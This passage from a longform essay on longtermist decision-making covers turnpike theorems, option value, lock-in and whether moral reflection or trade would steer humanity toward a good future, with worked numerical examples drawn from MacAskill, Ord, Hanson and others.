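A standard model of economic growth shows how quickly the influence of the ending fades. In each period, people consume part of their output and save the rest, which becomes the next period's capital. Output is proportional to capital raised to a power called the capital share. The value of each period is the logarithm of its consumption, multiplied by a discount factor once for each period of delay. Suppose the capital share times the discount factor is 0.3.

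People who want to leave nothing behind save nothing in the last period. With one more period to come, a 1 per cent increase in saving adds 0.3 times as much to the total as a 1 per cent increase in consumption. People should therefore divide their output between saving and consumption in the ratio 0.3 to 1, which means saving 0.3/1.3, or 23.1 per cent. With two more periods to come, the weight on saving is 0.3 + 0.09, and the best rate is 0.39/1.39, or 28.1 per cent. Each extra period adds a smaller amount to the weight, and the best rate approaches 30 per cent.

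The last column of the table shows a different ending, in which people in the final period value what they leave behind as highly as what they consume, so they save half of their output.

| Periods remaining | Saving rate, nothing left at the end | Saving rate, half left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 0.294 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.299 | 0.301 |

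The two groups disagree completely about what to do at the end, but five periods before the end their saving rates differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Over 100 periods with nothing left at the end, the best saving rate rounds to 30 per cent in all but the last four periods.

People who disagree about value along the way would choose different saving rates in nearly every period, not just the last few. If the capital share is one-third, a discount factor of 0.9 gives the 30 per cent saving rate in the example. Someone who shares Ord's objections to discounting would use a factor of 1 and save 33 per cent, while someone who used 0.6 would save 20 per cent.

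### Agreeable plans

The economists Peter Hammond and James Mirrlees turned this into a method for planners who don't know how long they have. *Agreeable Plans* (1973) starts from the fact that long-run planners only have to choose how to begin and can settle the rest later. Hammond's 1975 summary of the idea, included on the University of Warwick's *Growth and Exhaustible Resources* page, compares this first part to an overture. An agreeable plan leads to a nearly optimal path as long as the horizon is distant and people learn where it is far enough in advance.

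Saving 30 per cent is such a plan in the growth model. Suppose that people save 30 per cent this period, then learn how many periods remain and plan the rest perfectly. If only one remains, their mistake is as bad as losing about 1.5 per cent of this period's consumption. If two remain, the loss is 0.13 per cent, and if five remain, it is less than 0.0001 per cent. People who expect very different futures can therefore agree on this period's saving rate, because those who turn out to be wrong lose little.

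This is the best formal support for MacAskill's hope that people with different visions of the future could aim for the same intermediate position. If he is right about his societal primary goods, such as abundance and peace, a society that builds them up is on the turnpike. The mathematics also shows what must be true for this shared approach to work.

### When the turnpike fails

Faulwasser and Grüne explain that people must be able to reach the turnpike, and that there must be no other state, or cycle of states, where they could stay indefinitely and do better on average. If the ending requires a particular condition, they must also be able to get there from the turnpike. Even then, many of the theorems cover only some cases. Trélat and Zuazua's general theorem for non-linear systems applies when the turnpike already comes close to satisfying the conditions at the start and the end. They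 show that the result holds from any starting point only for a simpler class of problems, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

The turnpike can move over time. In *Turnpike Theory*, McKenzie (1976) proved theorems for an economy whose conditions change, using the idea of stocks that people can reach from one another. The best paths from different starting points can then converge even if the economy never settles down. Change is therefore less of a threat to the result than states that people can't leave.

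Increasing returns are a more serious problem. In many growth models, a mixture of two workable plans is at least as good as the average of the two, so there is nothing to gain by going to extremes. A railway is different, because half of a line between two cities may be nearly useless. The landscape of six societies has the same property, since its peaks are at positions 2 and 6 but the height at position 4, halfway between them, is only 2. With a valley like this, the best place for a society to stay may depend on where it starts.

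Whether that happens depends on how patient people are. If they give every period equal weight and have a long future, the landscape has a turnpike, since even a society at 5 should cross to 9 and remain there. But if the future is endless and each period counts for less than about 62 per cent of the one before, a society at 5 should stay where it is, while a society at 6 should climb to 9. Two societies with the same values and knowledge would remain apart permanently because they started on different sides of the valley. If both peaks were at 9, even perfectly patient people would have two equally good places to stay, and which one they should choose could depend on the final target.

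So the turnpike theorem doesn't justify hill-climbing. A hill-climber at 5 never finds the turnpike at 9, even though it is the best route to almost any distant target. Under the theorem, planners can mostly ignore the end of the journey, but they still have to know where the best lasting state is and how to reach it.

### Which picture fits a civilisation?

In the growth model, everyone agrees on how to score each period, but people who compare futures for humanity do not. The mathematician Zaslavski says the turnpike property means that the best paths depend mainly on the function that measures cost or value, and hardly at all on the conditions at the two ends. This is reassuring for people who disagree only about those conditions, but a dispute over the measure can change the whole path.

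How much the turnpike can help therefore depends on whether people value only the end state or every period along the way. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow were concerned with the stock of goods at the final date. People who care only about the end state may want very different ones and still share a route, because earlier periods matter to them only as preparation. They may therefore have less need to settle on an end state before they start. People who think every period counts in its own right have less room for agreement. If some of them value bliss and others value knowledge and friendship, they will want to live differently throughout, not only at the end.

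This holds only if people can still convert what they build along the way into any of the ends they might want. Wealth is easy to convert into many things, but not everything. From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton fields. The cotton brought in money, but most of the sea dried up, and nobody has been able to use the money to restore it. Environmentalists who would regard the settlement of other stars as a catastrophe face the same problem. A civilisation that spread across the galaxy to gather resources could later put them to many uses, but could hardly restore the galaxy.

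The theorem also assumes that people will have time to leave the turnpike. If a government or a technology could make a society's arrangements permanent with little warning, people might get stuck in a condition that was meant to be temporary. In the growth model they lose little by misjudging the date, but someone who needed a final stock of exactly 3 fish would fail completely if the end came while the stock was still at 3.64.

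The landscape also has trouble with disputed values, because its heights come from one moral view. Suppose that on another view the same six societies score 9, 6, 2, 4, 5 and 3, the reverse of the original order. On the first view, people at position 2 should cross the valley if they have at least four periods. On the second, they should take one step back to position 1 and stay there. Better forecasts of how each society would work would not help them choose, because people who hold the two views would still disagree about whether crossing the valley leads to a better society.

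The turnpike and landscape models suit different choices. Malaria treatments, basic science and ways of avoiding war are useful on the way to nearly every future that people seriously want, and pursuing them rarely means giving up one destination to approach another. The turnpike is the better guide for these, and the dispute about the ideal can mostly wait. The landscape is the better guide for choices that involve several connected institutions or that people can't undo, such as who should own space or how to share power in a world government. In these cases, the first step can favour one destination over the rest, even if people call it an intermediate position.

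## What keeping options open is worth

People who don't know which destination is best have a reason to put off a first step that favours one of them, because they may know more later. *Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until then.

Suppose humanity must choose between two irreversible futures. One is worth 100 and the other nothing, and people have no idea which is which. Choosing now is worth 50 on average. Waiting reduces the value of either future by 10, but people will then choose correctly with probability *q*, so waiting is worth 100*q* − 10. This beats choosing now only if *q* is above 0.6. If *q* is 0.8, waiting is worth 70.

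Waiting may also be dangerous. With a 20 per cent chance of losing everything in the meantime, people have only an 80 per cent chance of using their better judgement, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 80 − 10 = 54. If the chance of loss is 30 per cent, waiting is worth 46, and they should choose now.

| Chance of losing everything while waiting | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
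| 10% | 44 | 62 | 80 |
| 20% | 38 | 54 | 70 |
| 30% | 32 | 46 | 60 |

Even people who were sure to choose correctly after waiting should choose now if the danger is above 40 per cent.

### Roads and forests

Economists first worked out option value for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

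Suppose a planner can build a smaller road through a single forest now or wait a decade to decide. Building now brings in 1 unit more this decade than leaving the forest alone. After that, the road will be worth 10, and the forest, if it is still there, will be worth either 4 or 14, with equal chances. The forest's average value is 9, so a planner who compares only the averages builds now and gets 11 in total. If she waits, she finds out what the forest is worth. She then builds the road and gets 10 if the forest is worth 4, and keeps the forest if it is worth 14. This gives her 12 on average, so she should wait, even though the road is worth more on average both now and later.

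Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

option value = E[max] − max E

The first term is the average result if she learns the facts and then picks the better option, here 12. The second is the result if she picks the option with the better average, here 10. The difference can't be negative, because someone who learns more can still do what she would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, have simply used averages. Henry showed that this practice leads to too many irreversible decisions.

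A positive option value doesn't always justify waiting. If the road brought in 3 extra units this decade instead of 1, building at once would be worth 13. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) argues that a business should go ahead with a project only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the choice between two futures, when *q* is 0.8, the information raises the average result by 30, from 50 to 80, and getting it means giving up 10.

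Waiting is also pointless if people will learn nothing from it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the chance to learn as a condition for option value, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher (1974) assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is reasonable for a forest but less so for a new kind of society, since people may discover how it works only by living in it. A small trial of the kind Popper favoured could then be worth more than leaving everything as it is.

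*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for delay holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail even when people do learn, if they are very unwilling to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another.

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is also a matter of degree, because effects may fade by themselves or people may undo them. If the planner could tear up the road and replant the forest at a cost of 3, building now would be worth 11.5 on average. Waiting would still be better, but its advantage would be half as large.

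### Not knowing what people will want

The planner in the forest lacks a fact about the world, but people may also keep options open because they don't know what they will want later. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who choose a menu now and will pick one thing from it later. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu drawn from it, and allowed two menus combined to be better than either alone. Kreps showed that someone who chooses like this behaves as if she is uncertain about her future tastes. Ahn and Sarver give the example of a diner who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak, and so prefers a restaurant that serves both.

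Sadowski writes Kreps's rule as

*V*(*A*) = Σ *μ*(*s*) × max *u*ₛ(*x*)

Here *A* is the menu, *s* is a taste the diner might turn out to have, *μ*(*s*) is its probability, and *u*ₛ(*x*) is how good dish *x* is by that taste. For each taste, the menu is worth as much as its best dish. If the two tastes are equally likely, and the diner values the dish she wants at 10 and the other at 4, a steakhouse that serves only one of the dishes is worth 7 and a restaurant that serves both is worth 10. A third dish that she would never order adds no value.

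Planners today are in a similar position, because they don't know whether their descendants will care most about happiness, knowledge or wild nature. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies the idea to assets such as biodiversity and the atmosphere. It finds that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason to conserve them, and that under certain conditions this uncertainty has the same effect as a lower discount rate. Ahn and Sarver also study people who completely overlook a taste they later turn out to have. Planners may make the same mistake and still conserve too little, because nobody today can list every value that people will hold in a thousand years.

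Under Kreps's rule, a menu is better the more it satisfies whatever the diner ends up wanting. This is harmless for dinner but not for a civilisation, because if our descendants came to enjoy cruelty, a wider choice of victims would count as an improvement.

### Washing out and lock-in

Perhaps few choices are irreversible over thousands of years. Empires have fallen, religions have disappeared, and most ancient laws have no force today. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines *persistence scepticism* as the view that the effects of all events short of the extinction of civilisation, even world wars and global dictatorships, eventually fade. If this is right, people have little long-run reason to delay choosing a constitution, because later generations will reopen the question anyway.

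MacAskill and his co-author Assadi reply that this view supports less than people think. If AI systems killed everyone and then built their own civilisation, that civilisation would still have originated with humans, so a consistent sceptic would have no long-run reason to prevent those deaths. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, adds that the universe might not stay empty even if humans died out. He thinks another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually, and puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this region of space at around 50 per cent. That leaves roughly a 25 per cent chance that nobody would settle it. If all these civilisations were equally good, preventing human extinction would be worth only about a quarter as much as it would if the region were otherwise certain to stay empty.

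MacAskill's main reply is that this century may differ from all earlier ones, because history could settle after a long unpredictable period, as a roulette ball bounces around before settling in a slot. In the past, rulers died, could not choose the values of the next generation, and lost power to rivals or new inventions. He thinks advanced AI could remove each of these sources of change. A government could train an AI system to enforce its constitution, keep copies in several places, and use the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Rulers might live indefinitely or design citizens who would never want to rebel. In space, star systems may be so much easier to defend than to attack that the first owners could keep them for good.

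Lock-in can happen in steps. In MacAskill's example, leaders secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first of these terms, and the chance halves in each later one. They have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If the chance stayed at 10 per cent in every term, they would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting 50 terms.

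MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill also expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. These figures are guesses about technologies that don't exist. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a sceptical reply, objects that nobody is very sure what the world would be like after such events, so we can't say much about how present actions would affect it.

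But an event can have permanent effects even if nobody can tell whether they are good. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade to stamp out the Cathars, a Christian sect, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. Apart from the killing, nobody can say whether the loss of Catharism has made the world better or worse. The sceptical reply is therefore a strong objection to steering the far future but a weaker one to leaving it open. People have most to gain from learning more before they make a choice when that choice is permanent and nobody can foresee its results. One example, taken from the reply itself, is that space treaties written today could be worse than those that superintelligent systems might help people write later.

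How to weigh survival against open options also depends on whether effects last. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also reduce diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the government adds 1 by preventing extinction and subtracts 5 by making the future worse. People should reject it, although it would be the right choice under *Maxipok*, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If the harm affected only the first tenth of the future's value, the loss would be 0.5, and people should accept the government. The gain and loss are equal if the harm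 affects a fifth of the future's value.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that futures split sharply enough into very good and nearly worthless ones for Bostrom's rule to be safe, because different groups may divide up space, with some using their share well and others badly. The total value of the future could then fall anywhere between those extremes, and a slightly better division of space would be a lasting improvement even if it prevented no catastrophe.

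### The price of delay

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom considered how much value is lost by delaying technological development. For a utilitarian who adds up all welfare, every year of delay is a huge loss, because the resources of space could support enormous numbers of good lives. Yet, as *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts, he concluded that such a utilitarian, if also neutral about risk, should make minimising existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four."

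A long delay can lose an enormous amount of value and still matter less than a small change in the risk of extinction. If a civilisation could expect a billion equally good years, waiting 10,000 years would lose one part in 100,000 of their value, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of delay. On this scale, the loss from waiting in the first example would be 0.001 instead of 10, and waiting would be better as long as *q* was above 0.50001. By Ord's formula for advancements, too, the loss from a delay doesn't grow with the length of the future, whereas the value of survival does.

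The danger of waiting can matter far more than this cost. With *q* at 0.8 and a negligible cost, waiting beats choosing now only if the chance of losing everything is below 37.5 per cent. Over 10,000 years, that requires a risk below about 1 in 210 per century. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6. If the risk stayed that high, waiting would be better than choosing now only if it lasted less than about 260 years, which helps explain why he wants humanity to reach safety before starting its long reflection. However, only the extra risk from waiting counts, because a risk that humanity would still face after choosing is no reason to choose sooner.

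Lock-in makes it more valuable to learn more before choosing, because a mistake would be permanent, but it also makes waiting riskier, because somebody else may choose first. If a majority deliberates for a century and a minority seizes power in the meantime, its deliberation will have been useless.

The loss from waiting is also much larger for anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, since none of them would live to see the end of a 10,000-year delay. Those people might reasonably object to going without cures so that distant generations could choose better. Delay can also mean missing a chance to act. In 1959, when nobody could profitably exploit Antarctica, twelve countries signed a treaty that set aside disputes over who owned it. They had to sign promptly to leave the question of ownership open, because a similar agreement would have been harder to reach once someone had found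 a way to make money there.

### When more options are worse

In the first example, the worst outcome after waiting is to end up with nothing. But more time and better technology may also make a terrible future possible. Suppose that people still choose correctly 80 per cent of the time, and that half their mistakes now lead to a future worth −100. Waiting is then worth 80 − 10 − 10 = 60. If all their mistakes lead to that future, waiting is worth 50, no better than choosing now.

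Someone who expects to choose badly may prefer fewer options. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extend Kreps's theory to people who sometimes want to limit their own later choices, such as a dieter who picks a restaurant with no desserts. Societies can do the same, as Germany did with its 1949 constitution, which forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity or its basic democratic principles. *Weak point in "most important century"* treats lock-in as frightening by default, but allows that permanently protecting human rights could be good.

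Closing off only the terrible future would raise the value of waiting from 50 back to 70 in the second case. This is better than closing off everything, if people can tell which option is terrible. They can be fairly confident about slavery or torture, but much less confident about whether to create new kinds of minds or leave the stars empty.

Options also have no value if the people who hold them won't use them well. MacAskill notes that a world dictator could leave every future open, since he might later reflect on his values or give up power. But he would have a strong reason to keep his position, so futures that required him to leave it would be very unlikely. Similarly, a *q* of 0.8 is only an assumption about how well people would judge after waiting. If *q* were 0.5, they would lose 10 by waiting without improving their chance of choosing well.

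### Optionality as a goal

Indy Johar of Dark Matter Labs treats keeping options open as the aim instead of a means to better choices. In an essay for Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, he defines *civilisational optionality* as a civilisation's room to respond to shocks, including those nobody can foresee. He calls optionality the "first-class asset" and wants investors to rank projects by how much they expand this room. Dark Matter Labs is setting up a pooled investment vehicle along these lines.

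Johar contrasts this with longtermism, which he thinks aims at mere continuity. A civilisation could keep its institutions, technologies, elites and archives and still lose almost all the other ways it might have developed. This is a fair warning against aiming only at survival, but few of the writers he has in mind do that. Bostrom counts a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, and MacAskill wants a wide variety of futures to stay possible.

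The essay is more original on how options disappear and how people can create them. Arrow and Fisher's planner only has to leave the forest alone to keep options open. Johar thinks that options are shrinking without anyone deciding to close them, because damage to the climate, soil and water makes food and energy prices swing, widens inequality and pushes countries into conflict. A government dealing with one shortage after another has little room to plan. He therefore wants investments that repair something basic and also open new possibilities. Richer soil, for example, would hold more water and carbon, and caring for it could lead to better sensors, small farming robots and mixed crops that are now too complicated to manage. He also suggests protecting the Himalayan water systems on which billions of people depend, and cooling a city by about 7.5°C.

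Most of these projects make sense if options are only a means, because they reduce the danger of waiting. His stronger claim is that losing options is an effectively infinite loss, since nobody can list the futures it removes. This would make it impossible to compare most large decisions. Demolishing a dam closes off futures that depend on its electricity, and keeping it closes off futures that depend on a free-flowing river. Nobody can list either set, so both losses would be infinite. The unlisted futures also include terrible ones, which are good to rule out.

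Johar would avoid irreversible commitments unless they were strictly necessary to prevent collapse. In the first example, this rule would stop people from choosing the future worth 100 even after they knew for certain which one it was. In option value theory, an option is worth keeping only while someone might still have a good reason to use it.

A better argument for valuing options in themselves starts from John Locke's example of a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he is delighted to talk to, and who would have stayed even if the door had been open. By Kreps's rule he loses nothing, because he would not have chosen to leave. Many people think that he is still less free, and that this matters. If it does, people in an excellent society have some reason to keep alternatives available even if nobody will choose them. But they would have to weigh this freedom against other goods,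 and might still rule out an option that led only to disaster.

### Who keeps the options open

Keeping options open requires someone with the power to stop others from closing them off, and whoever has that power could use it to do the same. Johar warns that the body he proposes, which would coordinate money and authority over long periods, may mistake its own picture of the world for the world itself and so close off futures in the name of protecting them. He wants it to invite dissent, treat its aims as hypotheses, and remain ready to change or dissolve.

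MacAskill suggests giving important laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He also thinks such terms would suit decisions that nobody yet has the wisdom to make, such as how to use the resources of space and what rights to give AI systems.

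An expiry date helps only if people obey it. Those who benefit from an arrangement may entrench themselves before it ends, and MacAskill concedes that rivals could spend enormous resources competing for influence over its renewal. They may even feel a duty to do so. A democrat who could make democracy permanent might think it reckless to leave fascism possible, and a fascist would say the same about democracy. A law requiring all other laws to expire could restrain them both only if it outlasted them, so it would not be safe to let that law expire.

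Slowing AI development raises the same problem. MacAskill suggests that one country, or a coalition, could build a large enough lead to slow down without losing it. He accepts that this could produce a single extremely powerful body, so he prefers a lead in which several companies or democracies share power.

The first example gives a rough test of whether such a guardian is worth having. With *q* at 0.8 and a 20 per cent chance of losing everything, waiting was worth 54. Suppose a guardian cuts this chance to 5 per cent but has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing. People then have an 85.5 per cent chance of keeping the choice, and waiting is worth 58.4. If the chance of tyranny is 20 per cent, waiting is worth only 50.8, less than without a guardian. The guardian is worth having only if the chance of tyranny is below about 16 per cent.

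## Whether reflection would find a good destination

The value of an intermediate position depends on the choices people later make from it, and the examples of waiting assumed that people would usually choose well.

Optimists expect better judgement because many moral disagreements rest on disagreements about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they disagree about how it would change the behaviour of doctors and families, and evidence could lead them to agree. Other disagreements come from reasoning errors that people would correct once someone pointed them out. More knowledge and more time should reduce both kinds of disagreement.

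*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, adds an argument from history. If people had settled the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and settlers today might take factory farming. Every past society has made serious moral errors, so it would be surprising if ours were the first to avoid them. The blogger also argues that anyone who doubts the value of more reflection should want less of it, since people are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount now. That doesn't quite follow, because more reflection might make no difference.

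A narrow target need not be hard to hit for people who aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this comparison in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to their argument that near-best futures are a narrow target. They ask whether people would aim at the good, whether those who did would agree on what it is, and whether trade could make up for disagreement.

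### Would most people aim at the good?

Reflection alone would produce a mostly great future only if most people with power reached the correct moral view and wanted to act on it. If that were likely, it would hardly matter who was in charge, because even a world dictator would work out what was best and bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of their early readers believed this.

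The motive they mean is wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. A donor to a wildlife charity has this motive if she would switch to another cause on learning that it mattered more, but not if she gives simply because she loves wildlife, even if protecting wildlife happens to be best.

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable. But these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once people have plenty of them. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of desires both want a cure for malaria. If they could design lives in detail, the first might choose unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would think nearly worthless. Some present agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until 1890, when its president, facing demands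 from the United States government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection, so their views have had little chance to drift apart. Suppose two walkers leave the same spot and each take 100 one-metre steps in random directions. They will typically end up about 14 metres apart, or about 140 metres after 10,000 steps. But if each step also took them a tenth of the remaining distance towards the same tree, they would typically stay within 3 or 4 metres of each other however long they walked. Whether reflection leads to agreement therefore depends on whether something, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, draws people towards one moral view.

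The World Values Survey finds that as countries industrialise and then move to knowledge-based economies, people's values shift from traditional to secular and from survival towards self-expression. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this shift is evidence of moral discovery. People brought up with modern values will naturally think history has been heading in the right direction. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries won wars, because such values suit industrial economies, or because trade rewards countries that conform. None of these causes would necessarily continue if human labour had no economic value.

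On some moral views, the world has become worse in some ways. Factory farms did not exist in 1900 and now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. A utilitarian who thinks that more happy people make the world better might also regret smaller families. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the United States would have over a billion people. Much past progress also came about because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued their case, which farmed animals and people who will never be born cannot do.

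Greater wealth might make people more generous. The richer people are, the less they benefit from spending an extra dollar on themselves, so even a slight concern for others could eventually lead them to spend most of a vast fortune on others. But the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. Some may be saving to give later, so this figure may understate their generosity. Selfish wants may also never run out, since someone could want to collect ever more galaxies.

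Patient altruists might come to own a larger share of the world's wealth, because they save while others spend. But people can be patient for selfish or misguided reasons, and the big decisions may come before savings have had time to grow.

### Would those who tried agree?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreement is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, people with enough time and help might discover them. But the truth could be so strange or demanding that people would not act on it, or would avoid learning it, much as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If there aren't, people's conclusions will depend on where they start and how they choose to reflect. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are happiest, including kinds that no human has ever had, and on what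 sort of brain or machine produces them most efficiently.

The first half of this argument depends on a guess about how alien the moral truth would be. People do sometimes accept moral conclusions that go against their interests. In the nineteenth century, Britain spent heavily on naval patrols against the slave trade, from which it had once profited greatly. The second half depends on the target being narrow. On an easygoing view, two people who roughly agreed could each find the other's ideal future good enough.

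### Trade without agreement

People who never agree might still each get most of what they want. A rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because few other people want them as much. Ord calls exchanges that people make for moral reasons *moral trade*. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in exchange for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

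Dividing the reachable galaxies between groups with different values could produce huge gains. Most people might be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small group might want as much happiness as possible. If that small group took the other 20 billion or so reachable galaxies, both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for.

Groups that want the same resources can sometimes share them. Suppose one group values only bliss, another values only wisdom, and each controls half of everything. Separately, each gets 50 per cent of the most it could get. If they could build a society of blissful and wise people that achieved 80 per cent of what each wanted, both would gain 30 percentage points. But two groups that value the worship of different gods may have nothing to trade, even though their views look more alike.

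Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, pointed out that compromise can also spare rivals the losses of a struggle for power. If two equally strong groups fought for complete control and destroyed a fifth of all resources, each could expect 40 per cent of the original total on average, compared with 50 per cent if they split everything peacefully.

Trade helps least when several groups believe that value keeps growing in proportion to resources, because they all want the same galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if 1 in *N* people are altruistic in the relevant way, they will make up about 10 in *N* of the people with such unlimited wants. If 1 person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists would then be about 1 per cent of that group. If everyone in the group had equal resources and there was nothing they could usefully share, the altruists would get about 1 per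 cent of the value they hoped for, and less if they disagreed among themselves.

The greatest danger is threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat vast numbers of them. Suppose people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out such threats and spend the rest well, and each unit spent on harm cancels the value of 50 units spent well. The future's score then falls from 100 to 99 − 50 = 49, so it is no longer mostly great. At 2 per cent, the score is 98 − 100 = −2, which is worse than extinction, which scores 0.

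The table gives the essay's verdicts on whether trade would lead to a mostly great future, depending on which moral view is correct.

| Correct moral view | People carry out some threats | People prevent such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, good and bad are combined first, and bad does not weigh much more than good | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Likely |
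| Value has a ceiling, and good and bad are counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has no ceiling | Uncertain at best | Unlikely, unless rival views can share resources |

Preventing threats is therefore very valuable on several views, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. Trade also requires power to be widely spread, since a handful of rulers may include no one who holds the right view. It further requires that majorities not ban things that matter little to them but a great deal to minorities.

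The timing of trades also matters. People today might give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life. Once they were rich, more galaxies might be the only thing left for them to want, and they would be much harder to satisfy. This complicates the case for waiting, because a long wait could make people wiser but lose some of the best opportunities to trade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that self-interest would produce the good of the whole future if nobody aimed at it, even though bakers and brewers helped to make the world rich by working for their own living. People who look after themselves have little reason to create happy strangers, and might create contented servants whose lives were poor or bad. Even if knowledge is valuable in itself, people who want it only because it is useful will acquire less of it, just as someone who buys books to be well read will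 own fewer than someone who wants as many as possible.

They conclude that widespread agreement on the right view is unlikely. They consider partial agreement combined with trade more promising, but think a mostly great future is not likely even if nothing blocks either route. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill had put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent because of some of these arguments, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after closer analysis.

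MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that someone who expects no agreement should still act as if agreement is possible, rather than seize as much power as she can. Suppose she holds a billionth of all power and manages to increase it a hundredfold. In a world without agreement, that might raise the future's value from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if she controlled everything. In a world where humans and other minds tend to agree, surviving futures might achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value, so raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000 would be worth a millionth of the best feasible value. They think a person can raise that chance by more than this. The comparison assumes that she cares equally about both worlds.

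### Objections to a long halt

Critics of the long reflection often object to halting hard-to-reverse changes rather than to the reflection itself. Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that many small choices add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much stronger control than preventing nuclear war, and he thinks that control would amount to a world government.

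Hanson also argues that the halt would change people's values. Generations who grew up in a static world of moral debate might come to see that world as ideal. If ending the halt required a strong consensus, small groups could prolong it, perhaps for ever. If a hundred groups each had a veto and an independent 95 per cent chance of being ready to move on, the chance that all of them would be ready at once would be only about 0.6 per cent.

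Supporters can reply that, as in Ord's version, people need to forbid only a few acts, such as settling other star systems, while ordinary life keeps changing. This would require much less control, but it would let people's values drift for reasons unrelated to good argument.

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach a long reflection without first making the choices it was meant to examine. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government or a single dominant power. People might also have to enhance their own minds to think well enough, though whether to do so is one of the main questions for the reflection. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* notes that if reducing risk always uses up options, it may make no sense to treat safety and reflection as separate stages.

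Stocker also thinks people would break the halt. A delay of 10,000 years would require about 500 generations to give up gains for distant strangers. Suppose a group can settle space now for a gain of 10, or wait and receive 12, but gets nothing if it waits and anyone else goes first. It should wait only if it is more than 83 per cent confident that everyone else will wait too. With nine other groups deciding independently, it would need about 98 per cent confidence in each of them. Stocker expects only authoritarian institutions could keep everyone waiting.

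In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Larks (2022) argues that a halt to material progress would make people worse at thinking. Groups that misunderstand the world lose out in war and commerce, and engineers succeed by reasoning carefully. Without these tests, ideas might spread because they were enjoyable or made their believers look good. Without growth, people could gain only at each other's expense, so they would use moral arguments to claim a larger share. Larks adds that he knows of no great advance Japan produced while it was closed to most of the world.

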